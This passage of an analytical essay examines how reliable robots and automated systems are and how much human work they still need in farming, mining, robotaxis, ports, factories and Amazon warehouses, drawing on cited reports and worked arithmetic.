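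Those omissions make the figure hard to use. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99.5%. If it succeeded 4,800 times out of 5,000, the true rate is very close to 96%. The press accounts also give only a rate for "the task", without saying what counted as one success. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, only about 66% of containers would be right. If it is the rate for a full container, the robot places about 99.6% of brackets correctly, which is a tenth as many errors per bracket.

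Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of work but only in simulation. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, the model practises five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 episodes. With so few episodes, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the simulation doesn't include wear on the robot's hands. Changing the scenes makes the test harder but also more useful, because most employers need a robot that works in more than one room.

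The two results are compatible. A robot can be at 96% on one well-chosen task and at 61% across ten varied ones.

### How many robots one person can tend

Whether 96% is good enough depends on how much human help the other 4% takes. Consider a robot that attempts 500 cycles in an eight-hour shift, where a cycle is one bracket picked and placed. At 96% success it fails 20 times. If a person needs three minutes to clear each failure, the robot takes up an hour of that person's time, so one person can tend eight robots. The general formula is:

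robots per person = minutes in the shift ÷ (cycles × failure rate × minutes per failure)

At 99.9% success, the robot fails once every two shifts and needs an average of a minute and a half of help per shift, so one person can tend 320 robots. The table applies the formula to a site with 100 robots.

| Success rate | Robots per person | Failures at the site per shift | Human minutes at the site per shift |
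|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 8 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 99% | 32 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 99.9% | 320 | 50 | 150 |
| 99.99% | 3,200 | 5 | 15 |
| 99.999% | 32,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Raising reliability from 96% to 99.9% cuts the staff from 13 people to one, who is busy for less than a third of the shift. At 99.99%, the site needs only a quarter of an hour of human work per shift, but someone must still be available because that work comes at five unpredictable times. An operator can clear some failures over a video link, but this moves the work elsewhere without reducing it.

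Whether the owner can send everyone home for the night depends on the last fractions of a percent of reliability and on how the robots are connected. If they work separately, a robot that fails can be left until morning. At 96% reliability the average robot would stop after about 24 minutes, so almost no work would get done overnight. At 99.9%, about 39 of the 100 would have stopped by the end of the shift, and at 99.99% about five, which many owners would accept. But if each robot passes its work to the next, one failure stops the whole line. The chance of getting through a shift without any failure is then below 1% at 99.99% reliability, about 61% at 99.999%, and 95% at 99.9999%.

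The figures for robots per person are also upper limits, because several robots can fail at once. With eight robots at 96% and failures at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average of about six running, with the other two under repair or waiting for it. A firm that wants more of its robots running will assign fewer to each person.

A robot can recover from some failures by trying again, but failures tend to repeat. A bracket that is wedged under another one is still wedged on the second attempt. If half of the failures happen again, one person can tend 16 robots. If second attempts also had a 96% chance of success, only 0.16% of cycles would need help and one person could tend 200.

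### How fast the remaining failures can go

The optimistic reading is that failure rates are falling quickly and will keep falling. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. If that pace continues, Playground expects the top system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year.

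A robot that succeeds 80% of the time is still far from running unattended. It fails 100 times in a 500-cycle shift and needs five hours of help, so one person couldn't keep up with two of them. Playground also notes that robots are still slow. But if developers halve the failure rate every six months, robots will go from 96% to 99.9% success in under three years. That improvement means cutting failures by a factor of 40, which takes a little more than five halvings.

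On a pessimistic reading, each halving of the failure rate is harder than the one before. Suppose that 15 of a robot's 20 failures per shift come from brackets that tangle in the bin. An engineer who redesigns the bin removes all 15 and raises the success rate to 99%. The other five might have dozens of causes, such as a torn label, a glove left in the bin or low sun on the camera, so no single repair removes many of them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cycles happens to a given robot once in 200 shifts, which leaves little data to learn from. The remaining failures may also take longer to clear. If they take 30 minutes each instead of three, one person can tend 32 robots with a 99.9% success rate rather than 320.

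Large fleets help with this. A thousand robots doing the same work would encounter that one-in-100,000 problem five times per shift, and a software update could give them all the solution. This advantage is smaller where every site is different, and it doesn't last when a supplier changes the packaging or the factory starts making a new product, since either can cause failures no robot has encountered before.

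Growth in the number of robots also keeps people occupied. If the failure rate falls to a tenth while the number of robots grows tenfold, the robots need as much human help as before. Developers can reduce that help by building machines to clear other machines' failures. People would then deal only with the cases that neither machine can resolve, which are likely to be the strangest ones.

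## What people still do on farms, in mines and in transport

Farming is the best precedent for the claim that machines can take over nearly all the work in a sector. It employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). Farm output grew greatly over the century, on almost the same amount of land.

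Some of the work moved off farms instead of disappearing. In 1900 farmers bred and fed nearly 22 million work animals for power. Later they bought tractors and fertiliser, and the people who make those count as factory workers. The figures therefore understate the labour needed to grow food, though not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

The decline then stopped. USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor* reports that the number of people working on American farms has been roughly stable since 1990, and that hired jobs in agriculture rose from 1.07 million in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024. Farmers are bringing in far more seasonal workers from abroad. The government certified about 48,000 such positions in fiscal 2005. Western Ag Network's *New AFBF Market Intel Report Reveals H-2A Program Use Continues to Soar* (2026) gives a figure of 398,258 for fiscal 2025, and Farm Policy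 News (2026) reported a further 17% rise early in fiscal 2026. Part of this growth probably replaces workers without legal status, whose share of crop workers has fallen since 2000, so an eightfold rise in positions doesn't mean an eightfold rise in hand work. But employers must house these workers and pay for their travel, and many would presumably rather buy a machine if a good enough one existed.

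### Grain and soft fruit

Wages and contract labour make up 12% of costs on the average American farm and 40% on farms that grow fruit and nuts. The difference comes mostly from the plants. A field of wheat ripens all at once, and a combine harvester cuts, threshes and cleans the grain in one pass, without having to spare the plant. Satellite guidance steers the machines on more than half of the land planted with maize and soybeans. John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, introduced a tractor in 2022 that can till a field with nobody in the cab, and it aims to offer driverless equipment for every step of growing maize and soybeans by 2030. People still load seed, clear blockages, make repairs and move machines between fields. There isn't much labour left to save, because one person in a combine can harvest more than 100 acres a day.

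Strawberries ripen a few at a time over weeks or months. A picker has to find the ripe ones under the leaves, pick them without bruising them, and come back a few days later for more. Suppose that picking $1,000 worth of berries costs a grower $300 in wages. If a robot misses or bruises a fifth of the crop, the grower loses $200 of the $300 saved in wages before paying for the robot. If a person picks a berry every two seconds and a robot arm takes eight, the grower also needs four arms to replace one picker, and those arms will go unused for most of the year.

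Growers and plant breeders can sometimes change the crop to suit the machine. In California they developed a tomato that ripens all at once and has a skin tough enough for a mechanical harvester. Dimitri and colleagues note that by the late 1960s machines routinely harvested tomatoes, cotton and sugar beets. Those tomatoes go into cans and sauces, where a few dents don't matter. People still pick most tomatoes sold fresh. Many fruit growers have settled for equipment that helps the picker, such as conveyor belts that carry the fruit and hydraulic platforms that replace ladders. The USDA Economic Research Service suggests these aids may be one reason women's share of farm labourers rose from 18.6% in 2009 to 26.4% in 2022.

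Several companies have failed trying to automate more farm work. Abundant Robotics, a Californian firm, built a machine that sucked apples off the tree through a vacuum tube, and it harvested commercially in New Zealand in 2019. The firm closed in 2021 because it couldn't raise enough money to turn its prototypes into a product. Small Robot Company, a British maker of robots that map and treat weeds, went into liquidation in 2024 after failing to find investors. Both firms had machines that worked to some extent, so their failures are better evidence about cost and financing than about technical feasibility. The growing season makes financing harder because it slows testing. Engineers can test a new version of a warehouse robot the week after they find a fault, but if they find one at the end of the apple harvest, they may have to wait until next year or move the machine to the other hemisphere.

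### Milking robots

Dairy farming has no off season, which makes it a better market for robots. A robot can milk a cow with nobody present. The cow walks into a box-like stall on her own, usually for the feed in it. The robot identifies her by her tag, finds her teats with a laser or camera, cleans them, attaches the milking cups, removes them when the milk stops flowing and lets her out.

Even so, few American dairy farms use milking robots. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026) found robots on 1% of dairy farms in 2016 and 4% in 2021. The farms with robots produced 6% of the country's milk in 2021. Among farms with 150 to 499 cows, 13% had robots that year, compared with 3% of farms with 500 or more and almost none of those with fewer than 50. The table adds together what farms paid their workers and the value of the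 family's unpaid work, per 100 pounds of milk in 2021 dollars.

| Cows on the farm | Labour cost with robots | Labour cost without robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–149 | $6.62 | $10.23 | −35% |
| 150–499 | $2.88 | $4.63 | −38% |
| 500 or more | $3.22 | $2.95 | +9% |

The difference on the largest farms is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a saving. Many of these farms milk in large parlours where a few workers handle hundreds of cows an hour. A box robot serves about 60 cows, so a farm with 1,600 would need roughly 27 robots. On smaller farms, the robots can't explain the whole gap, because farmers who own robots tend to be richer and to have newer barns.

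Farmers seem to have used much of the saved time to produce more milk. On farms with 50 to 149 cows, operators with robots spent 0.19 hours on each 100 pounds of milk, against 0.35 hours for those without. But they also had more cows, and each cow gave more milk. Multiplying the averages suggests that the operators of a farm with robots together worked about 13 hours a day, compared with about 14 on a farm without them, and produced two-thirds more milk. A model by Floridi et al. (2013) also predicts that herds grow once robots reduce the work of milking. On farms with 150 to 499 cows, operators with robots spent more of their own time per 100 pounds than those without, but paid about 44% less for hired labor. Owners may be watching the robots instead of paying people to milk.

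Someone still has to fetch cows that won't come to the milking robot, treat sick animals, deliver calves, clean the equipment and answer its alarms, sometimes at night. "Still need experienced labor to keep robots running," one owner told AgProud, a farming magazine. The agricultural economics magazine Choices notes that workers with these skills may cost more than the milkers they replace, so the net saving is uncertain.

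McFadden and Raff estimate that robots raise a dairy farm's net returns by 13%, after adjusting for how the farms that buy them differ from others. Their simpler comparison found a gain of $1 per 100 pounds of milk, which could have been due to chance. If robots do pay, one explanation for why so few farms have them is that the purchase is hard to undo, so it can be worth waiting. Hyde, Stokes and Engel (2002) modelled the decision this way in *Optimal investment in an automatic milking system*. They found that it depended mostly on whether the robot would last longer than the parlour it replaced, and that the terms of the loan and the farm's existing debts made little difference. Engel and Hyde concluded in a related study that a farmer who was certain the robot would last longer should always buy. So a farmer with a ten-year-old parlour that still works has good reason to wait, even if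 robots would be the better choice for a new barn. The survey is consistent with this explanation, since the newest barn on farms with robots was nine years old on average, against 17 on other farms. Low adoption in 2021 may therefore have had as much to do with the age of existing parlours as with any fault in the robots.

### Driverless trucks in mines

A haul truck in an open-pit mine repeatedly carries rock from the digger to a crusher or a waste heap. The mining company builds the road, maps it and decides who may use it. In a driverless zone, the trucks follow set routes by satellite positioning, and other vehicles carry transmitters so that the control system can track them. The work goes on day and night for years. The owners of wheat fields, milking stalls and mine roads can all make the surroundings uniform, and milk and ore, at least, provide a steady flow of work.

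The trade journal Mining Technology reported that China had 562 driverless haul trucks in 2024 and 2,090 in July 2025, and put Australia second with 1,024. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) raised the Chinese figure to 3,843. These counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still be driven by a person, so the number of drivers replaced is smaller. Still, the trucks clearly work at scale. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material. Pitts puts the total for the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu's largest driverless trucks at more than 11.5 billion tonnes.

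Mining Technology found that five countries had more than 90% of the world's automated and remotely controlled mining equipment, and that ten of nearly 300 mines had about 30% of it. The technology suits big mines, which can spread the cost of mapping, networks and a control room across many trucks, but it is now reaching smaller sites. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines. The cement maker Heidelberg Materials plans to convert more than 100 quarry trucks.

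Mines with driverless trucks still need many workers. In a mine that runs around the clock with four crews, a fleet of 50 ordinary trucks needs at least 200 drivers. If the trucks drive themselves, and each crew has three people in a control room and seven looking after the trucks' sensors, radio network and breakdowns, the mine needs 40 people for this work. Some of them can work far away. Rio Tinto supervises its mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mining companies retraining workers for the changed roles. People also still operate most of the diggers, because blasted rock breaks differently every time, and they place explosives, repair roads and change tyres that are taller than they are. Total employment in Australian mining has grown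 since the driverless trucks arrived, mainly because the country mines more, although that is little comfort to a truck driver who can't move to Perth.

### Taxis and trucks on public roads

Driverless taxis are a harder test because no company can close a city to other traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was serving the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had about 4,000 cars in October. Stumpf relays a report that it plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

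The best figures on Waymo's robotaxis come from California, where the company must file them with a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, but 47.9% of those were without a passenger, leaving about 17.3 million paid miles. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, examined the same filings from August 2023 to December 2025 and found that 46% of miles were empty. The share had fallen to 41% by the spring of 2026 before it rose again, so growth alone hasn't solved the problem of empty miles.

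When the software in a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it sends a request to a remote human assistant. The assistants answer questions or suggest a path but don't steer, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo said that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, though Human Progress notes that they have since relaxed the rule.

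Waymo had 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty, but some of the cars may be parked or charging, so it is fairer to compare hours. The fleet was driving about four million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. On these assumptions, one hour of remote assistance supports 17 hours of driving, so Waymo has automated about 94% of the labour of driving. Cleaning, charging, repairing and retrieving the cars also takes labour, but the company doesn't publish how much.

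*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven American companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often their cars need remote help. The California filings now show that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car that drives 190 miles a day, the fleet's average in February, would stop for help about once a day. The rate per mile did not change between the second and third quarters, so an empty car uses as much of the assistants' time per mile as a full one.

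At that rate, 3,000 cars would make about 19,600 such stops a week, and the 70 posts would provide 36 minutes of an assistant's time for each. Few stops can take that long. Assistants have other duties, such as dealing with collisions, but some of the time is probably spare capacity for sudden peaks. Waymo had too little spare capacity in December 2025, when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

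Remote assistants can also make mistakes. The senator's office describes a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, so some of the work that remains after the driving is automated has left the country.

Waymo is still unusual. In August 2026 it provided every paid driverless ride in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, while Tesla operated there under the kind of permit a limousine company has. Competition from Waymo may already be affecting human drivers where the company is established. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise that found Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though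 the timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause.

Long-distance trucks are further behind, although motorways are simpler than city streets. Aurora, the leading American company, began running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. By January 2026 they had covered about 250,000 miles, roughly what two or three long-haul drivers cover in a year. For most of that distance, an observer sat in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. A fully loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, so it has to recognise hazards from further away. Drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, hitch trailers and deal with customers, and Aurora plans to leave that work to people at either end of the route. Its competitor Kodiak started in conditions more like those of a mine, with driverless trucks that carry sand to oil wells in Texas, largely on private roads.

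### Container ports

A container terminal should be easier to automate than any public road. The containers come in standard sizes, the land is private and engineers can lay it out for machines. A terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles since 1993. In the most automated terminals, driverless vehicles carry containers between the ship and the yard, automatic cranes stack them, and people in an office operate the cranes that load and unload the ship. Workers on board still attach and release the rods and locks that hold the containers in place, and others plan the loading, repair machines and deal with damaged containers.

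Port automation has had disappointing results. McKinsey's *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) found that operating costs at automated terminals were 15 to 35% lower than at conventional ones, but that productivity was also 7 to 15% lower. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than others. In the World Bank's ranking of ports by how quickly they handled ships in 2023, the highly automated Yangshan port in Shanghai came first, and Salalah in Oman, where people drive the cranes and trucks, came second. Such comparisons can mislead, because ports with expensive labour or little space are more likely to automate, and union contracts limit what American ports can do. But if automation made ports much faster, the difference should be easier to see.

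An uneven workload is a likely reason. Ships run late and arrive together, and each brings thousands of containers that lorries and trains collect in a different order. A conventional terminal can call in more dockers on a busy day, and an experienced crane driver can improvise when a container isn't where it should be. An automated terminal has a fixed number of machines, and one that stops in the wrong place can hold up the rest.

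Automating can still be profitable for the terminal. Suppose a staffed crane costs $3,000 an hour and moves 30 containers, or $100 each, while an automated one costs $2,000 an hour and moves 27, or about $74 each. The terminal saves about a quarter of its handling cost, but a ship with 3,000 containers and four cranes spends nearly 28 hours in port instead of 25. The shipping company pays for the extra hours, and it can take its ships to another port.

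## What people still do in factories and warehouses

A factory owner has more control over the work than a port operator, because the owner chooses the product, orders the parts and decides when they arrive. Some owners have used that control to run machines with nobody on the floor. Engineers call this lights-out production, since robots don't need lighting. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, traces the ambition to the 1980s, when high costs and poor sensors held it back. Machine Design's *Barely There* describes plants that run entirely this way as exceptions.

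A "lights-out" factory, with nobody on the production floor, can still need people to maintain, set up, program, supply and repair the machines. The labour it uses per unit is the total hours these people work, including contractors and staff in other buildings, divided by the output. Suppose a workshop makes 10,000 metal parts a week and used to employ 60 operators for 40 hours each, or 14.4 minutes of work per part. Now nobody stands at the machines, but one person at a time watches them on screens around the clock (168 hours a week), four technicians maintain them (160), three engineers program them and set up new jobs (120), two people bring metal and take away finished parts (80), and outside contractors repair them (72). That makes 600 hours a week, or 3.6 minutes per part, which is 75% less labour than before.

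How long the machines can run unattended also matters. A machine that takes 12 hours to work through a full rack of parts removes the need for a night shift, but the day shift still has to refill the rack.

### Factories that run in the dark

The usual example of automated manufacturing is Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls. *Machine Design* repeats an estimate that Fanuc's robots build about 50 robots every 24 hours. Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories*, which covers each plant, describes less complete automation. The machining plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends, and robots handle every step of making servo amplifiers, the units that power the motors. But people and robots together assemble the heavy parts of Fanuc's moulding and wire-cutting machines. When the company opened a robot factory near Mount Fuji in 1981, press reports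 said it had about 100 workers, roughly a fifth of what a conventional plant would have needed. Most of them assembled robots by day, and one person watched the machining at night. The whole company now employs around 10,000 people, including those who design, sell and service the machines.

Chinese firms have opened many "dark factories" in the past two years, but the best accounts of them mention the people who remain. At Shenyang Machine Tool, more than ten large machining centres run day and night while small rail vehicles bring them parts. A worker there used to look after one or two machines. *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (邹, 2026) describes a night-shift inspector who still watches temperatures and the positions of parts from a monitoring room beside the floor. Such a person is hard to remove, Singh explains, because most factory monitoring software can report that a tool is wearing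 out but can't order the machine to change it, so somebody has to be awake to read the report. 人民網日本語版's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) describes an ore-processing plant run by employees in a control centre two kilometres away.

Automated lines at two other Chinese factories still need some workers. 谢 (2026) reports in *一线调查 被AI重塑的工厂* that one machining line at the engine maker Yuchai went from more than 100 people to a few, who maintain and monitor it. Workers elsewhere in the workshop still fit parts by hand, while cameras check that they use the right parts in the right order. At the appliance maker Gree, a 480-metre line for the outdoor units of air conditioners went from over 70 people to 20, according to *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026). Gree puts the line's automation rate at 80%, but the line still needs more than a quarter of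 its former workers. An automation rate usually measures the share of steps that are automated, and the remaining steps may be the ones that take people longest. These reports come from Chinese state media, rely on what the companies told reporters, and don't count outside contractors.

Press reports can overstate how automated a factory is, as happened with Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing. The company's founder, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated". New Atlas reported that the whole factory is 100% automated, with no humans working on the production lines. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) said only that robotic systems do most of the work. Lei's and Xinhua's statements can both be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes are key. All About Industries reports that moulding and sheet-metal work at Xiaomi's newer air-conditioner plant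 in Wuhan need no human intervention "under normal conditions", and that machines do 94% of the internal transport. It gives no figure for assembly, which is usually harder to automate than these tasks.

The people who stay do different work. A Yuchai team leader with 14 years in the workshop started out operating a single machine and now has to know the whole line. In *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, Zitz (2026) expects manufacturers elsewhere to need fewer operators and more technicians, trainers and automation specialists.

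### Which products suit unattended machines

Nearly all of these examples involve rigid parts made in large numbers with few variants. Unlike a metal part, a cable or a piece of cloth changes shape whenever somebody picks it up. Singh finds that the most convincing examples of unattended production are cells that make a single part for weeks, and that workshops with short runs rarely earn back the cost of such equipment.

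The length of a production run matters so much because the setup time is spread across every part in it. Suppose a technician takes four hours to prepare a machine for a new part. In a run of 10,000 parts, that adds less than 1.5 seconds of human work to each. In a run of 20, it adds 12 minutes, which might be longer than a person with hand tools would take to make the part.

Designers can make assembly easier to automate by simplifying the product, but this sometimes makes automation less worthwhile. In the 1980s IBM designed a printer, the Proprinter, for robots to assemble. It had about 32 parts, which snapped together without screws, while a comparable printer had about 150. A person could also assemble one in roughly three minutes, so using robots saved little labour.

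### Three retreats

General Motors made the largest early attempt at an automated car factory. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, and in 1982 GM formed a joint venture with Fanuc to make robots. GM opened the Detroit-Hamtramck plant in 1985 with about 260 robots and a fleet of driverless carts. Many of the systems were new and had to work together from the start. Press accounts describe robots that sprayed paint on one another, smashed windows or fitted the wrong parts, and GM trucked some cars to a much older factory for repainting. Months after opening, the plant was running at about half its intended speed.

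GM had meanwhile begun a second experiment, almost the opposite of the first. In 1984 it and Toyota reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, with many of the former workers and fairly ordinary machinery. Toyota's managers taught the workers to stop the line when they saw a fault and to improve their own jobs. According to Womack, Jones and Roos in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Fremont needed 19 hours of labour per car and had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, compared with 31 hours and 130 defects at a traditional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. The comparison shows how much labour GM could save without the robots, but it doesn't measure what the robots did, because Framingham was not one of the highly automated plants. GM spent the following years trying to copy Toyota's methods elsewhere.

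Tesla later bought the Fremont building and tried something close to Smith's plan there. It designed the line for its Model 3 car with far more automation in final assembly than other manufacturers use, and aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. It made about 2,400 in the whole last quarter of that year. Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyors that carried parts to the line because it didn't work. Robots also had trouble placing soft fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. In April 2018 the chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated".

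Tesla replaced some of the machinery with manual work, planned to hire about 400 people a week for several weeks, and built another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. Production reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June. The company's workforce grew from about 37,500 to 48,800 over the year, although these figures include people in other factories and in sales. Robots continued to do nearly all the welding of car bodies.

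Adidas used automation to try to make shoes close to its customers. Most of its shoes come from Asian factories with many workers and then spend weeks at sea. Its two Speedfactories, in Ansbach in Germany and near Atlanta, used computer-controlled knitting, cutting and moulding. Each employed about 160 people, and together they were supposed to make a million pairs a year, while Adidas was selling more than 400 million. The machines could make only a few kinds of shoe, mainly running shoes with knitted uppers. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both factories and move some of the technology to suppliers in China and Vietnam, who already made most of its shoes and could use the machines for a wider range.

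Today's technology could have prevented some of these problems. Robots can now use cameras to identify the car in front of them and locate its door, which would have avoided many of GM's collisions. Engineers can also test a whole line in simulation before building it, which might have exposed the problem with Tesla's conveyors. Robots that learn from images and recordings handle soft materials better than those of 2018 did, so they might manage the mats or a wider range of shoes.

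Other mistakes had little to do with what robots could do. Even with better robots, GM would still have had to train its workers and introduce fewer new systems at once. Tesla's engineers found that the car didn't need the fibreglass mats and removed them, so a better robot would have automated a useless task. Adidas's two plants would still have been far from its suppliers of materials, and they made only a quarter of one per cent of its shoes, so the cost of engineering would still have been spread over few pairs. The three cases are therefore weak evidence that machines can't make cars or shoes, and better evidence that firms misjudge which tasks are ready to be automated and that people are the quickest replacement when they do.

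### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the standard statistics. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in use rose by 9% to five million. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, followed by the United States with about 38,500 and Japan with 36,219. IFR expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. In China, the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries together took more than 70% of the new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

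To compare countries of different sizes, IFR (2026) divides the number of robots by the number of manufacturing workers. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) report these densities for 2025, shown here with the number of workers per robot that each implies.

| | Robots per 10,000 workers | Workers per robot |
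|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| Sweden | 392 | 26 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Even South Korea has nine factory workers for every robot. If each robot does the work of three people because it runs day and night, South Korea's robots do about 24% of the combined work of robots and people. To do 90%, robots would have to be 28 times as common relative to workers. If the world's stock of robots keeps growing at 9% a year and its workforce stays the same size, the world will take about 23 years to reach South Korea's present ratio of robots to workers.

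Robot density has two weaknesses as a measure of automation. First, IFR counts only reprogrammable arms and similar machines that move along at least three axes. A bottling line or an oil refinery may need hardly any people and still have few robots by this definition, so density understates automation in such industries. Second, density depends on an accurate count of workers. IFR once put China at 470, ahead of Germany and Japan, but ameliakmichael points out in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that the employment figures used missed many people in private firms. Counting them lowers the density to 167. IFR has since published a figure of 166 for 2024, based on updated labour data. China has more robots than any other country, but it also has more than 100 million manufacturing workers.

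### Five steps in a warehouse

Warehouses mostly use another kind of machine, which IFR counts separately. Manufacturers shipped nearly 250,000 robots for professional services in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Many of these are low vehicles that carry goods across a flat floor, which is much easier than picking up an unfamiliar object. Machines have therefore taken over some steps of warehouse work more than others.

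| Step | What machines do at advanced sites | What people mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Unload cardboard boxes from some trailers | Unload mixed goods, deal with damage and wrong labels |
| Storing | Carry goods or whole shelves to and from storage | Put items into their places on the shelves |
| Picking | Take some kinds of item out of bins | Take out the rest |
| Packing | Cut and seal packaging around simple orders | Pack fragile, awkward or combined orders |
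| Loading | Sort parcels and bring them to the right door | Stack them in the vehicle |

Unloading trailers was once entirely manual. Boston Dynamics' robot Stretch can now unload up to about 700 boxes an hour, and the logistics company DHL agreed in 2025 to take 1,000 more of the robots. Loading trailers is harder because the robot must also find a stable place for each parcel among others of different sizes and weights.

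Amazon is a good place to see how people and robots work together, because it has many of both. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose robots slide under a set of shelves, lift it and bring it to a worker. Pickers who used to walk miles in a shift could now stand still, but they still did the picking. These are Amazon's approximate figures for robots and for employees of all kinds, excluding contractors such as most of its delivery drivers.

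| | Robots | Employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15,000 | 154,000 | 10 |
| 2019 | 200,000 | 798,000 | 4 |
| 2023 | 750,000 | 1,525,000 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 1,000,000 | 1,546,000 | 1.5 |

Amazon added both robots and employees for years, but after the pandemic the number of robots kept rising while the number of employees hardly changed. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the average Amazon facility had about 670 workers in 2024, the fewest in 16 years.

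Newer robots do some of the picking and shelving. Amazon's Vulcan, announced in May 2025, has force sensors in its hand, so it can push items aside on a crowded shelf without crushing them. Amazon's engineers reported in *Stow* (2025) that a robot of this kind had put away more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, about as fast and as tightly as people do. Vulcan works mainly on the high shelves, which spares workers from climbing ladders. Amazon said that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item it stores, and that it alerts a person when it needs help with the rest.

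A robot that can pick three-quarters of items can complete less than three-quarters of orders if some orders contain more than one item. If every item has a 75% chance of being one the robot can pick, it can complete 75% of orders for one item, 56% of orders for two and 32% of orders for four. People have to help with the rest. A warehouse can reduce the problem by storing difficult items separately, but it must then bring the parts of an order together, which adds work for people or machines.

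In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team aimed to eventually automate 75% of the company's operations. The team expected automation to let Amazon sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, avoiding the need to hire over 600,000 people. This would save about 30 cents per item. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team. If the plan works as described, each product will need half as much labour, but Amazon will still employ more than a million Americans.

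A warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, is the model for these plans. According to the documents, it used about 1,000 robots and employed a quarter fewer people in its first year than it would have without them. Amazon expected the reduction to reach half as it added more robots. These figures depend on Amazon's own estimate of how many people the warehouse would have needed without robots.

### Why a firm can automate and still hire

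Part of Amazon's hiring is for work that customers do themselves in a shop, where they take goods off the shelf and carry them home. An online retailer has to pay someone to do both, so it can employ a great many people even when its warehouses are efficient.

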